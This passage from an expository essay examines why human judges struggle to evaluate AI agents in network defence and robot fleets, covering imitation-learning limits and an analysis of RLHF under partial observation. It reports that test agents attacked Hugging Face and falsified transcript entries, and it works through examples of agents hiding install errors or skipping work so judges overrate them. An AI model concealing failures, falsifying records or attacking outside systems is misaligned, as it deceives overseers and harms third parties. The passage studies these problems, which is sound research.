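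The participants were more likely to protect the same machine again after a success than after a failure, but automated defenders were not. In the first ten rounds, the attacker moved at random about two-thirds of the time. If it chose among all six machines at random, protecting any one of them would succeed one time in six, so an early success was weak evidence that the choice was good. A judge who was swayed by success in the same way would give a lucky defender too much credit.

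There is less evidence from the field. At a 2022 exercise in Tallinn, Blakely, Billings and colleagues gave a prototype defensive agent to three of six teams, chosen at random (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, 2023). They collected the teams' own reports and measured how long the systems stayed up. They found improvements to make in the agent's automatic responses and in how it worked with operators. Three teams with the agent and three without are too few for a firm comparison, and uptime does not show whether an attack succeeded, because a system can stay up while an intruder copies its files.

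### How investigators reconstructed the July 2026 incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) illustrates how much work it can take to find out what AI agents did when nobody can read the whole record. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened.

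They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

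The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the incident. They used about $400,000 of computing credit and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, for example by looking for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, however, so the investigators believed they had only slightly more than 90 per cent of those agents' activity there. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. Their first visit gave them an incomplete picture, and they revised their report considerably after each of two further visits, as OpenAI supplied more data.

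Some doubts remained about the investigation. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was deceptive. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, easily spotted tests, but skilful ones might be impossible to detect.

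METR judged that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. The investigators were experts with access to the agents' raw reasoning, and they had only one incident to explain. A judge who compares runs during training has to do this repeatedly, with far less time for each run.

### Twenty robots in a warehouse

For the second example, imagine 20 robots that carry parcels through the aisles of a warehouse, with one agent choosing all their moves. At each step, every robot can go north, south, east or west, or wait. A *joint action* is one move for each robot, and the number of joint actions is

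5 × 5 × … × 5 = 5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625, or about 9.5 × 10¹³

Inspecting every possible combination of robot actions for a single step, at one a second, would take about three million years. Each additional robot multiplies the number of combinations by five. Over two steps, there are about 9.1 × 10²⁷ possible sequences.

A judge only has to assess the joint action that the agent chose, or compare two runs. But there are so many possible joint actions that she cannot know what the agent could have done instead. If the robots deliver 450 parcels an hour, she cannot tell whether 600 was possible.

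If the robots never affected one another, she could judge each robot separately and would have only 20 × 5 = 100 moves to consider. Robots at opposite ends of a building come close to this, but she can't judge robots separately when their paths cross.

Suppose a long aisle, one robot wide, connects the shelves to the packing area. Robot 7 enters the aisle from the shelves at step 10, because that is the shortest way out. At step 12, robot 12 enters from the other end, because that is the shortest way in. They meet at step 20. By then other robots have pulled up behind both of them, so neither can back out. The queue reaches the main crossing by step 40, and thirty parcels miss their deliveries.

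A judge who watches steps 10 to 12 sees two robots on short, clear routes. Each move looks sensible, and nothing has gone wrong. To object, she would need to know where both robots were going and work out when they would meet.

Problems can build up similarly in a single robot. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) survey robots that handle objects in multi-stage tasks. They warn that failures can be delayed, grow from small errors and be only partly observable. A robot may misunderstand its instructions early on, perform several steps competently, and cause damage only when it touches an object much later. It can also finish a task but behave unsafely along the way. Reviewing research up to April 2026, they find a shortage of safety tests for this kind of work. Anyone can see whether a single arm, such as the one Lin and colleagues tested, has folded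 the towel. A fleet of 20 robots is harder to judge, because each could succeed at its own errand while the fleet as a whole slowed down.

### Which robot caused the jam?

To improve the policy, training has to connect the late parcels with the moves that caused them. One method is to rerun the episode with a single robot's move changed and compare the number of late parcels. If robot 7 had waited outside the aisle, there would have been no jam, so the method attributes all 30 late parcels to robot 7. The same is true of robot 12, so the method attributes 60 late parcels to the two robots when there were only 30.

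The same method can also assign no blame at all. Suppose robots 7 and 12 have stopped one behind the other in the only exit. If either one is moved, the other still blocks the exit, so neither robot is blamed for any of the 30.

Game theory has a fairer rule, called the Shapley value. It starts with every robot doing something harmless, switches the robots to their real moves one at a time, and records how much worse each switch makes the outcome. It then averages these amounts over every possible order. In the aisle, the jam appears when the second of the two robots enters. Each robot is second in half of the orders, so each gets 15. In the exit, the first robot to stop causes the whole blockage. Each is first in half of the orders, so each again gets 15.

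The exact calculation requires the result for every subset of the robots, which for 20 robots means 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 reruns. Researchers can use a random sample of orders instead. They still need a simulator that reproduces the jam faithfully, and they have to decide what counts as harmless, since waiting is harmless outside the aisle but not inside it. A human judging which robot was at fault has to answer the same questions in her head.

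### Learning preferences about a team

A judge who compares two runs of the fleet gives one verdict on all 20 robots. Under the formula for comparisons, her choice is evidence about the difference in total return, but it does not reveal which robot caused it.

The simplest reward model would score each robot's move separately and add up the scores. In any one situation, it must learn four numbers per robot, one for each direction relative to waiting, or 80 in all. Suppose the true reward is 1 if robot 7 enters the aisle alone, 1 if robot 12 enters alone, and −30 if both enter. A judge prefers either robot entering alone to both waiting. From these preferences, the model learns that each move is worth 1 and predicts that both together are worth 2, so it recommends sending both robots in, which jams the aisle.

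Comparisons that include the jam would contradict this prediction, but separate scores cannot match all four outcomes. The model needs an extra number for each pair of moves by each pair of robots. With 190 pairs of robots and 16 pairs of moves, that adds 3,040 numbers, for a total of 3,120. If any combination of robots can interact in its own way, the total is 5²⁰ − 1. A choice between two runs supplies at most one bit of information. The simulated robots of 2017, each a single body on a screen, needed about 700 comparisons each.

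These totals overstate the problem somewhat, because a neural network applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, and most robots interact only with those nearby. Still, the network has to be trained on some comparisons in which the interactions matter, and a fleet that rarely jams in training produces few of them.

One remedy is to show the judge two runs that differ in only one robot's behaviour. Her preference then reflects that robot's behaviour, given what the other 19 did. The preference may not hold once training has changed the others. If robot 12 learns to wait at the aisle, robot 7 no longer needs to, but a reward model fitted to the old verdicts would still penalise robot 7 for entering.

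Network defence also has this problem when several agents share the work. If each CAGE 4 defender observes only its own subnet and the attacker moves from one subnet to another, a judge has to decide whether the first defender failed to contain the attacker or the second failed to keep it out.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

Human-factors researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the *fan-out*. It depends on *neglect tolerance*, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and on the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working well again. A simple estimate is

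fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs ten seconds of help, one person can manage seven. By the time she has helped the other six, the first needs her again. To manage 20 robots at ten seconds each, she needs them to work alone for 190 seconds at a time.

The estimate assumes that the robots need help at evenly spaced times, but in a jam several need it at once. If five stop together, the last waits 40 seconds before the person can start on it, while more robots join the queue. The estimate also assumes that she knows which robot needs attention, but robots 7 and 12 both appear to work normally until they meet in the aisle.

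Giving robots more autonomy reduces the time a person spends interacting with them but changes what the person's approval means. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment with four levels of autonomy, in which each participant monitored four agents searching for targets. At the lowest level, the person identified every object. At the second, the agent suggested an identification. At the third, the agent marked the object and the person confirmed or changed its answer. At the highest, the agent's answer stood unless the person overruled it.

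The last arrangement produces the least informative responses for training. When the person doesn't overrule an answer, she may have checked and accepted it, or she may never have looked at it. The busier she is, the more of these apparent approvals will be answers she never looked at. If the algorithm counts them all as approval, it will learn that the agents do best when she has no time to watch them.

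People can also intervene too soon. In a robot swarm, each robot follows simple rules about its neighbours, and the group needs time to settle after a command. Researchers call it *neglect benevolence* when leaving the swarm alone for a while improves the result. Suppose a swarm takes 30 seconds to form a line and looks disorderly for the first 20. An operator who repeats the command after ten seconds may make the robots start again, so the line takes 40 seconds instead of 30.

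The same timing can mislead a judge who compares recordings. If the clips end after ten seconds, the first swarm shows only disorder, and a second swarm that quickly forms a rough line but never straightens it would look better. In the 2017 experiments, judges watched clips of one or two seconds.

### Comparing the two examples

Each of the five obstacles to human judgement appears in both examples, but their severity differs.

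| Obstacle | Network defence | Robot fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Severe: sensors miss intrusions, and attackers hide | Smaller: the system can record every robot's position, though not every fault or loose parcel |
| Too much to read | Severe: logs and alerts arrive faster than people can read them | Severe for single moves, smaller for a speeded-up recording |
| Lack of expertise | Severe: few people can interpret an alert | Small for collisions, greater for planning routes |
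| Unforeseen consequences | Severe: an intrusion may do no visible harm for a long time | Moderate: many jams develop within minutes, and a simulator can replay them |
| Too little time | Severe during an attack | Severe when several robots need help at once |

The warehouse is easy to turn into a picture, although Amodei and Irving described both environments as non-visual. If someone draws the robots as dots on a floor plan and plays an hour of their movement in one minute, even a newcomer can see the queue grow from the aisle to the crossing. This would solve much of the volume problem and make the delayed consequences visible. A map of the computer network would also be easier to read than 52 bits, but it would not show an intrusion that no sensor had detected, and speeding it up would not reveal an attacker's plans for next month.

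The industrial example is therefore weaker evidence that people cannot judge the robots' behaviour, at least for a warehouse with good records and an accurate simulator. People still find it hard to tell which move caused a jam, or how much better the fleet could have done.

People can judge some results well in both settings. Staff know when they cannot log in or open a file, and CAGE 4's reward penalises the defender when ordinary users cannot do their work. Managers can count interruptions and compare important files with a clean copy. In the warehouse, anyone can recognise a collision or a dropped parcel, and a counter at the packing area measures throughput.

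Throughput takes time to measure, though. Suppose one policy delivers an average of 450 parcels an hour and another delivers 500, with counts varying as they would if parcels arrived independently. Over one hour, the average difference is 50 and its standard deviation is about 31, so the worse policy will sometimes come out ahead. Over eight hours, the average difference is 400 and the standard deviation is about 87, so this becomes very unlikely. Longer measurement does not help in the same way when service outages are used to judge security. In run B, every service worked normally until step 26, although the attacker had by then held a server for ten steps.

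## Why demonstrations fall short

If people cannot judge how well an agent defends a network or directs 20 robots, a developer might record experts doing the work and train a system to copy them. But this requires experts who do the task well, and even a system that predicts their actions almost perfectly can fail when it acts on its own.

### Hard to demonstrate or hard to judge

A double backflip by the simulated robot Hopper, like a single one, is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Hopper learned from 300 human judgements to turn over twice in each jump. A person watching a clip can count the turns, but a reward model that scored each moment separately failed to teach the behaviour, because a single moment does not show how many turns came before it.

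A video can serve as the demonstration, so that nobody has to steer the agent by hand. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a simulated agent that learned a backflip from one video. The method also used human ratings, so it still depended on human judgement.

For many people, summarising a document is easier than checking someone else's summary. Someone who has read a report carefully can write an accurate page about it, but checking another person's page means comparing every claim with the original and noticing what is missing. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people judging a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also cite evidence that people miss security flaws introduced by AI coding assistants. On such tasks, a developer may do better to train on work that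 careful people produced than on ratings of the model's work, though someone still has to decide whose work is careful.

In network defence and robot fleet control, an expert may neither know the best action nor recognise it when an agent finds it.

### The demonstrator's ceiling

Suppose a person at the sink should use hot water on greasy plates. She does so 80 per cent of the time and uses cold water by mistake the other 20 per cent. A robot that copies her gives hot water a probability p, and its average penalty in training is

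−0.8 × ln p − 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when p is 0.8, meaning the robot uses hot water 80 per cent of the time. A robot that used hot water 99 per cent of the time would wash the plates better, but its penalty would be 0.93, so training would pull it back towards 80 per cent. Training therefore doesn't reward the robot for doing better than the person.

The developer can get slightly past this ceiling by having the trained robot always take the action it rates most likely. This removes occasional slips, so the robot would use hot water every time. But if the person used cold water 80 per cent of the time, the robot would always use cold water.

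Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goal from her demonstrations, so in principle it could produce a better policy than hers. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) explain why it usually doesn't in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The standard methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so they treat the flaws in her behaviour as part of what she wanted.

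### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues' alternative, T-REX, starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the same formula as for comparisons to fit a reward model that gives better demonstrations a higher total reward, and then trains a policy on that reward. If the demonstrations show two, four and six clean plates, in that order, the reward model may learn that clean plates are good, and the policy may clean ten.

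T-REX was tested on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. It beat the best demonstration in seven of them. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long, close games.

In these tests the ranking came from the true score. The researchers also showed crowd workers pairs of videos and asked which performance was better. They labelled each pair with the most common answer from six workers. These labels were right between 63 and 88 per cent of the time, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. So the method can tolerate a good deal of error, at least when people are watching a video game. In a separate test on Hopper, it tolerated about 15 per cent of pairs being in the wrong order, but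 the researchers created those errors by randomly swapping neighbours in the ranking. If an analyst consistently ranks a quiet network above one where the defender interrupted people to remove an intruder, the reward model will learn her preference for quiet.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) tried to do without the human ranking in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's behaviour, adds increasing amounts of random action, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. It significantly outperformed the demonstrator on simulated robots and Atari games. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that noise may not steadily worsen performance in more complex domains.

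Even where the assumption holds, D-REX can also miss features that matter, because it treats any feature that is equally common at every level of noise as irrelevant. If the person at the sink never cleans the underside of a bowl, the noisy copies will rarely clean it either, and the reward model will give no weight to clean undersides. A person who checked the bowls could have corrected this.

The same paper gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator, for rewards that are a weighted sum of features:

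best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here d measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and γ is the discount. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the condition holds only if the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than 2. A method can improve on the demonstrator without meeting the condition, but the better the demonstrator, the more accurate the learned reward must be for the condition to guarantee improvement.

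### How small mistakes add up

A copying system learns only from situations that the demonstrator reached. One mistake can put it in a situation she never met, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

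extra cost ≤ ε × T²

T is the number of steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and ε is the rate at which the system departs from the expert's action in situations the expert reaches. The square arises because the system can make a mistake at any of T steps, and each mistake can affect up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the limit is 0.001 × 100² = 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

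The limit describes the worst case. If the first mistake ruins that step and all later ones, the loss over 100 steps averages about 4.9, which is within the limit but still nearly 50 times 0.1. Over 1,000 steps the limit reaches 1,000, which is the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The system first learns from the expert's own runs. Then it acts, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds her answers to the data, retrains the system on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. For a system with error rate ε in the situations that it reaches itself,

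extra cost ≤ u × ε × T

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When u is 1, the example gives 0.1. When the expert needs the equivalent of five lost steps to recover, it gives 0.5. When nobody can repair the damage, as when an intruder has already copied a file, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A system that only copied a person's laps kept falling off, even when it was given more of them, because the laps were all much alike and it did not learn to recover from its own errors. With DAgger, it stopped falling after 15 rounds of training. In a Super Mario game, the copying system often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, but with DAgger it learned to get free.

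The Mario expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the result of any move. A human expert has no such help, and under DAgger she must say what to do in situations that her skill has kept her out of. A dispatcher who never lets two robots meet in a narrow aisle gets no practice at clearing a jam of 20, so her answer may be a guess, which the system will then copy. A developer also can't always put the expert in those situations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns by watching a human driver, who could not safely enter the situations that a half-trained car gets into.

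### Copying the wrong cue

A recording shows what the demonstrator did but not what she was responding to. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A system that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on.

Suppose the recording has 10,000 frames and the driver brakes 20 times. The dashboard light in each frame shows whether she was braking a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after it, when the light is still on. With 40 errors, the rule predicts her actions 99.6 per cent of the time. But a car following this rule on the road never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. If an engineer covers the dashboard, the system has to learn from the pedestrian in front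 of the car instead.

This is *causal confusion*, in which the system mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. De Haan and colleagues produced it in several simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the system's input. In Pong, the extra information made the system better at predicting the demonstrator's moves but worse at playing. They also cite a driving simulation in which a system given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it. A developer who compared only their predictions would have chosen the first system. When driving, that system covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for the other, though the results varied widely between runs.

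The demonstrator may also know something that the recording lacks. Suppose an analyst ignores an alert because a colleague has phoned to say he is testing the server. A system that learns from the logs has no access to the call, so it may learn to ignore all alerts of that kind, or all alerts at that time of day.

De Haan and colleagues train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs (ten inputs give 1,024 subsets), then find out which subset the expert relies on. The algorithm can query the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, which requires an expert who knows the right answer. It can also let the system act and measure the return, but that requires the reward function that nobody could write. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where the person was looking, which is direct evidence about her attention. Switching to comparisons does not solve the problem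 by itself, since reward models also pick up misleading cues, even from large numbers of comparisons, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022).

### Why behaviour does not reveal a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning also has difficulty when the demonstrator makes mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the joint result of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a person's goals into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. An algorithm observes only the behaviour and has to infer both causes from it.

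Suppose a person can turn on a hot tap or a cold tap, and always turns on the cold one. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

| Value of hot water to her | Value of cold water to her | How she chooses | What she does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Takes the best option | Cold | Cold |
| 1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Cold | Hot |
| 0 | 0 | Follows a habit | Cold | Either |

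A person who turns on the cold tap may want cold water, or she may want hot water and have mixed up the taps. Watching her for longer would not settle it, because someone who always takes the worst option for one goal acts exactly like someone who always takes the best option for the opposite goal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner (a rule for turning a reward function into actions) that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

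Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the opposite of a person's real goal is about as simple as the goal itself. The explanation that she wants nothing and acts by rote is among the simplest. A description that people would find reasonable has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates, so it is probably much longer. The argument that it is longer is mostly qualitative, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, which nobody has precisely defined.

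Working systems avoid the problem by assuming that people are roughly rational. A common formula, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use as their starting point, becomes for two taps

P(cold) = sigmoid(β × (value of cold − value of hot))

with β at least 0. If she picks cold 73 per cent of the time and β is 1, cold water is worth 1 more to her than hot. If β were −1, the same choices would mean that hot water is worth 1 more. The formula rules out that reading by assumption, and no observation of her choices could have done so. The assumption is sensible for random slips but misleading for a repeated mistake. Someone who always forgets the underside of the bowl looks like someone who doesn't care about it.

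Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People infer one another's goals and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and how they make mistakes. A system with a few such assumptions and enough data might be able to do the same. Other kinds of data also help, and in the sink example one remark ("I thought that was the hot tap") could be enough. But the system would have to interpret such remarks too, since people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. For example, a tired person may skip the rinsing but still want a robot to do it.

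In network defence, an analyst giving a demonstration cannot always say which of her actions were mistakes. If she leaves a compromised server running, she may be keeping a service available on purpose, or she may have missed the intrusion. If she missed it, she cannot report the mistake because she does not know she made it.

### What larger datasets have changed

Language models usually learn to predict a huge amount of human text before training on demonstrations or judgements of a particular task. This *pretraining* is itself a form of imitation, and its scale eases some of the difficulties. Text by millions of people covers far more situations than one expert's recordings, including many in which somebody notices a mistake and fixes it. No single author knows everything in the text, so a model can have broader knowledge than any of them. Large collections of robot recordings could help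 in a similar way if they include recoveries from mistakes as well as smooth successes.

The older problems persist in recent robotics, however. *GABRIL* describes causal confusion as common, and *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and fail when someone moves the bowl. Lin and colleagues' robot arm still relied partly on being steered back to a demonstration.

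A bigger collection also mixes good work with bad. *Imitating the Imperfect* describes a method that infers how skilled the demonstrators were without asking anyone to rank them, which could raise the standard that a system copies. The method cannot supply a demonstration of something none of them could do, such as finding the best combination of moves for 20 robots. In security, even skilled analysts' logs would include days when they missed an intrusion, and doing nothing would look correct on those days. Someone would have to recognise the missed intrusions to remove those days from the data.

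## What comparisons teach when the judge sees only part of what happened

Training on comparisons doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the task, so in principle it could produce an agent that defends a network better than any analyst. But the theorem behind it assumes that the judge sees everything that happened, which is rarely true. Lang and colleagues worked out what an agent learns from RLHF when the judge sees only part of each run. Their results give conditions under which premise 4, the claim that training favours behaviour that judges wrongly approve, follows mathematically.

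### A judge who has to guess

Suppose a camera above the sink shows the top of each plate but not the underside. The judge thinks 80 per cent of the plates that look clean are clean on both sides and the rest are greasy underneath. If a clean plate is worth 1 and a greasy one −2, she values a plate that looks clean at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, whatever is on its underside.

The model of Lang and colleagues works the same way. The agent has access to the full state. The judge gets only an observation of each state, and from the whole sequence of observations, o, she forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability she gives to each trajectory s. She values what she saw at

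V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all trajectories s

and chooses between two runs by the usual formula for comparisons, with V in place of the true return G.

The standard algorithm takes no account of beliefs. It treats her choices as evidence about the trajectories themselves, so it credits a greasy plate with the 0.4 that she gave to a clean-looking one. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the algorithm learns

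G_obs(s) = V(o), where o is what the judge sees when s happens

up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy whose runs have the highest average G_obs, which measures how good they look, when it should be looking for the highest average G. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

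### When hiding an error pays

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the judge reads the log. The agent first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip. It may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on the chip, and it can set the install command to discard error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but a failed one doesn't appear if the agent discards the error messages.

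In the paper's appendix, installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, which represents how much the judge dislikes concealment. When only the drivers appear in the log, she assigns probability h to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − h to it never having tried to install CUDA.

| What happens after the drivers | What the log shows | True return | Value to the judge |
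|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error shows | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| The agent stops | Drivers only | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA fails and the error is hidden | Drivers only | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |

Hiding makes a difference only when the installation fails. The judge then rates a visible error at −4 and a silent log at 1 − h(5 + r), so hiding pays as long as

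h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, hiding a failure is advantageous unless the judge is more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The threshold falls to 50 per cent if r is 5 and to 20 per cent if r is 20.

Suppose r is 1, CUDA installs half the time, and the judge's suspicion is 50 per cent. An agent that shows its errors has an average return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the judge rates it correctly. An agent that hides them has an average return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. But the judge estimates the return from its failures at −2, so its average appears to be 4.5, and RLHF selects it.

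This agent doesn't use any knowledge that the judge lacks. It adds the instruction before it tries to install CUDA, so it commits to hiding a failure before any failure has occurred.

The worse a hidden failure is, the less suspicion the judge needs to deter the agent from hiding it. Suppose a week without an intrusion on a network is worth 0, a week with an intrusion that the agent reports and cleans up is worth −3, and a week with an intrusion that it conceals is worth −60. If the judge thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the agent has concealed an intrusion when the log is quiet, she will rate concealment lower than reporting. But at 5 per cent she also rates a truly quiet week at −3, the same as a week with a reported intrusion.

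### When the judge is too suspicious

A suspicious judge gives an honest agent a reason to prove that it has nothing to hide, even if the proof is wasteful. In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. With the default settings, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also ask for a detailed log that shows a success, but the judge would rather not read it.

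Installing NumPy adds 5 to the return, a failed installation subtracts 1, and the detailed log subtracts r when the installation succeeds. In the next table, r is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The table leaves out the return from Python, which is the same in every row. "Trust" is the probability that the judge assigns to a silent success when the log mentions only Python.

| What the agent does after Python | True average | How it looks at 10% trust | How it looks at 90% trust |
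|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that produces needless logs if the judge is sceptical, but once her trust passes 30 per cent, it selects the agent that skips the work and lets her assume that it succeeded. No level of trust leads it to select the default log, which is the best choice. Skipping NumPy always produces a silent log that she may mistake for a success, whereas an agent that attempts the work sometimes fails where she can see it.

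A judge's suspicion can also lead an agent to attempt work that isn't worthwhile. If CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. A judge whose suspicion is 90 per cent rates this at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An open attempt returns −2.5 on average, and she can see that the agent concealed nothing, so she rates it above stopping.

Making this judge more trusting would not help. If its suspicion is below 83 per cent, RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors. This is because that agent at worst leaves the same log as an agent that stopped, and occasionally it installs CUDA. Lang and colleagues prove that whenever success is possible but too unlikely to justify an attempt (here, a chance below one in three), no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the best policy.

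### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the judge's mistakes about a trajectory with an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At 50 per cent suspicion and with r = 1, the judge values both a hidden CUDA failure and stopping after the drivers at −2. The hidden failure is actually worth −5, which gives an overestimation error of 3, and stopping is worth 1, which gives an underestimation error of 3.

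They then define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the reference policy and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but a worse true return. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but spends the whole hour on last week's work, so the adviser ends up better informed but the research suffers.

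The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, a policy that looks best to the judge but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that does not look best.

The proof rests on a subtraction. For any policy,

how good it looks − how good it is = average E⁺ − average E⁻

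The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the left-hand side must be larger for it. For the right-hand side to be larger too, overestimation must be higher or underestimation must be lower. Higher overestimation in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation in a policy that is worse is called overjustification. In the CUDA example with even odds, the left-hand side rises from 0 to 1.5 entirely because of overestimation. In the NumPy example with the sceptical judge, it rises from −2.25 to 0 because the detailed log removes the underestimation.

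The agent that skips NumPy in front of a trusting judge counts as both. It raises overestimation from 0 to 4.5, and it lowers underestimation from 0.25 to 0 because it never has a silent success for her to overlook. The term "overjustification" fits this case poorly, since the agent hasn't justified anything.

Lang and colleagues follow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition does not require intent, and their test uses only average returns and average errors. An agent can therefore meet it without representing the judge or her beliefs, if training rewards the runs that she overrates.

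The theorem also doesn't establish how often RLHF ends up with a policy that is not the best. A judge can overrate the best available policy or underrate a worse one. She can also be misled about things other than the agent's own conduct. In another of the paper's examples, the agent's starting position is a matter of chance, and the agent gives up some real reward to make a bad position harder to recognise or a good one obvious.

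### When the judge's beliefs are known

The problem arises partly because the algorithm treats a judgement of how things looked as a judgement of what happened. If it were given the judge's beliefs, it could correct for them, but sometimes even that would not reveal what she wants. The sink example shows this, with an alternative set of values in the last column.

| What happened | What the judge sees | Her belief on seeing it | True value | Alternative value |
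|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate clean on both sides | Clean-looking plate | 80% | 1 | −1 |
| Plate greasy underneath | Clean-looking plate | 20% | −2 | 6 |
| Plate broken | Pieces | 100% | −3 | −3 |

A judge with the true values rates a clean-looking plate at 0.4, and so does a judge with the alternative values, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 6 = 0.4. Both rate a broken plate at −3. When β is 1, each judge prefers the clean-looking plate to the broken one 97 per cent of the time. No number of further comparisons could tell the two judges apart, even though a robot trained on the alternative values would leave grease on purpose.

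The alternative differs from the truth by −2 for a clean plate, 8 for a greasy one and 0 for a broken one. These differences average to zero under the judge's beliefs, since 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0.

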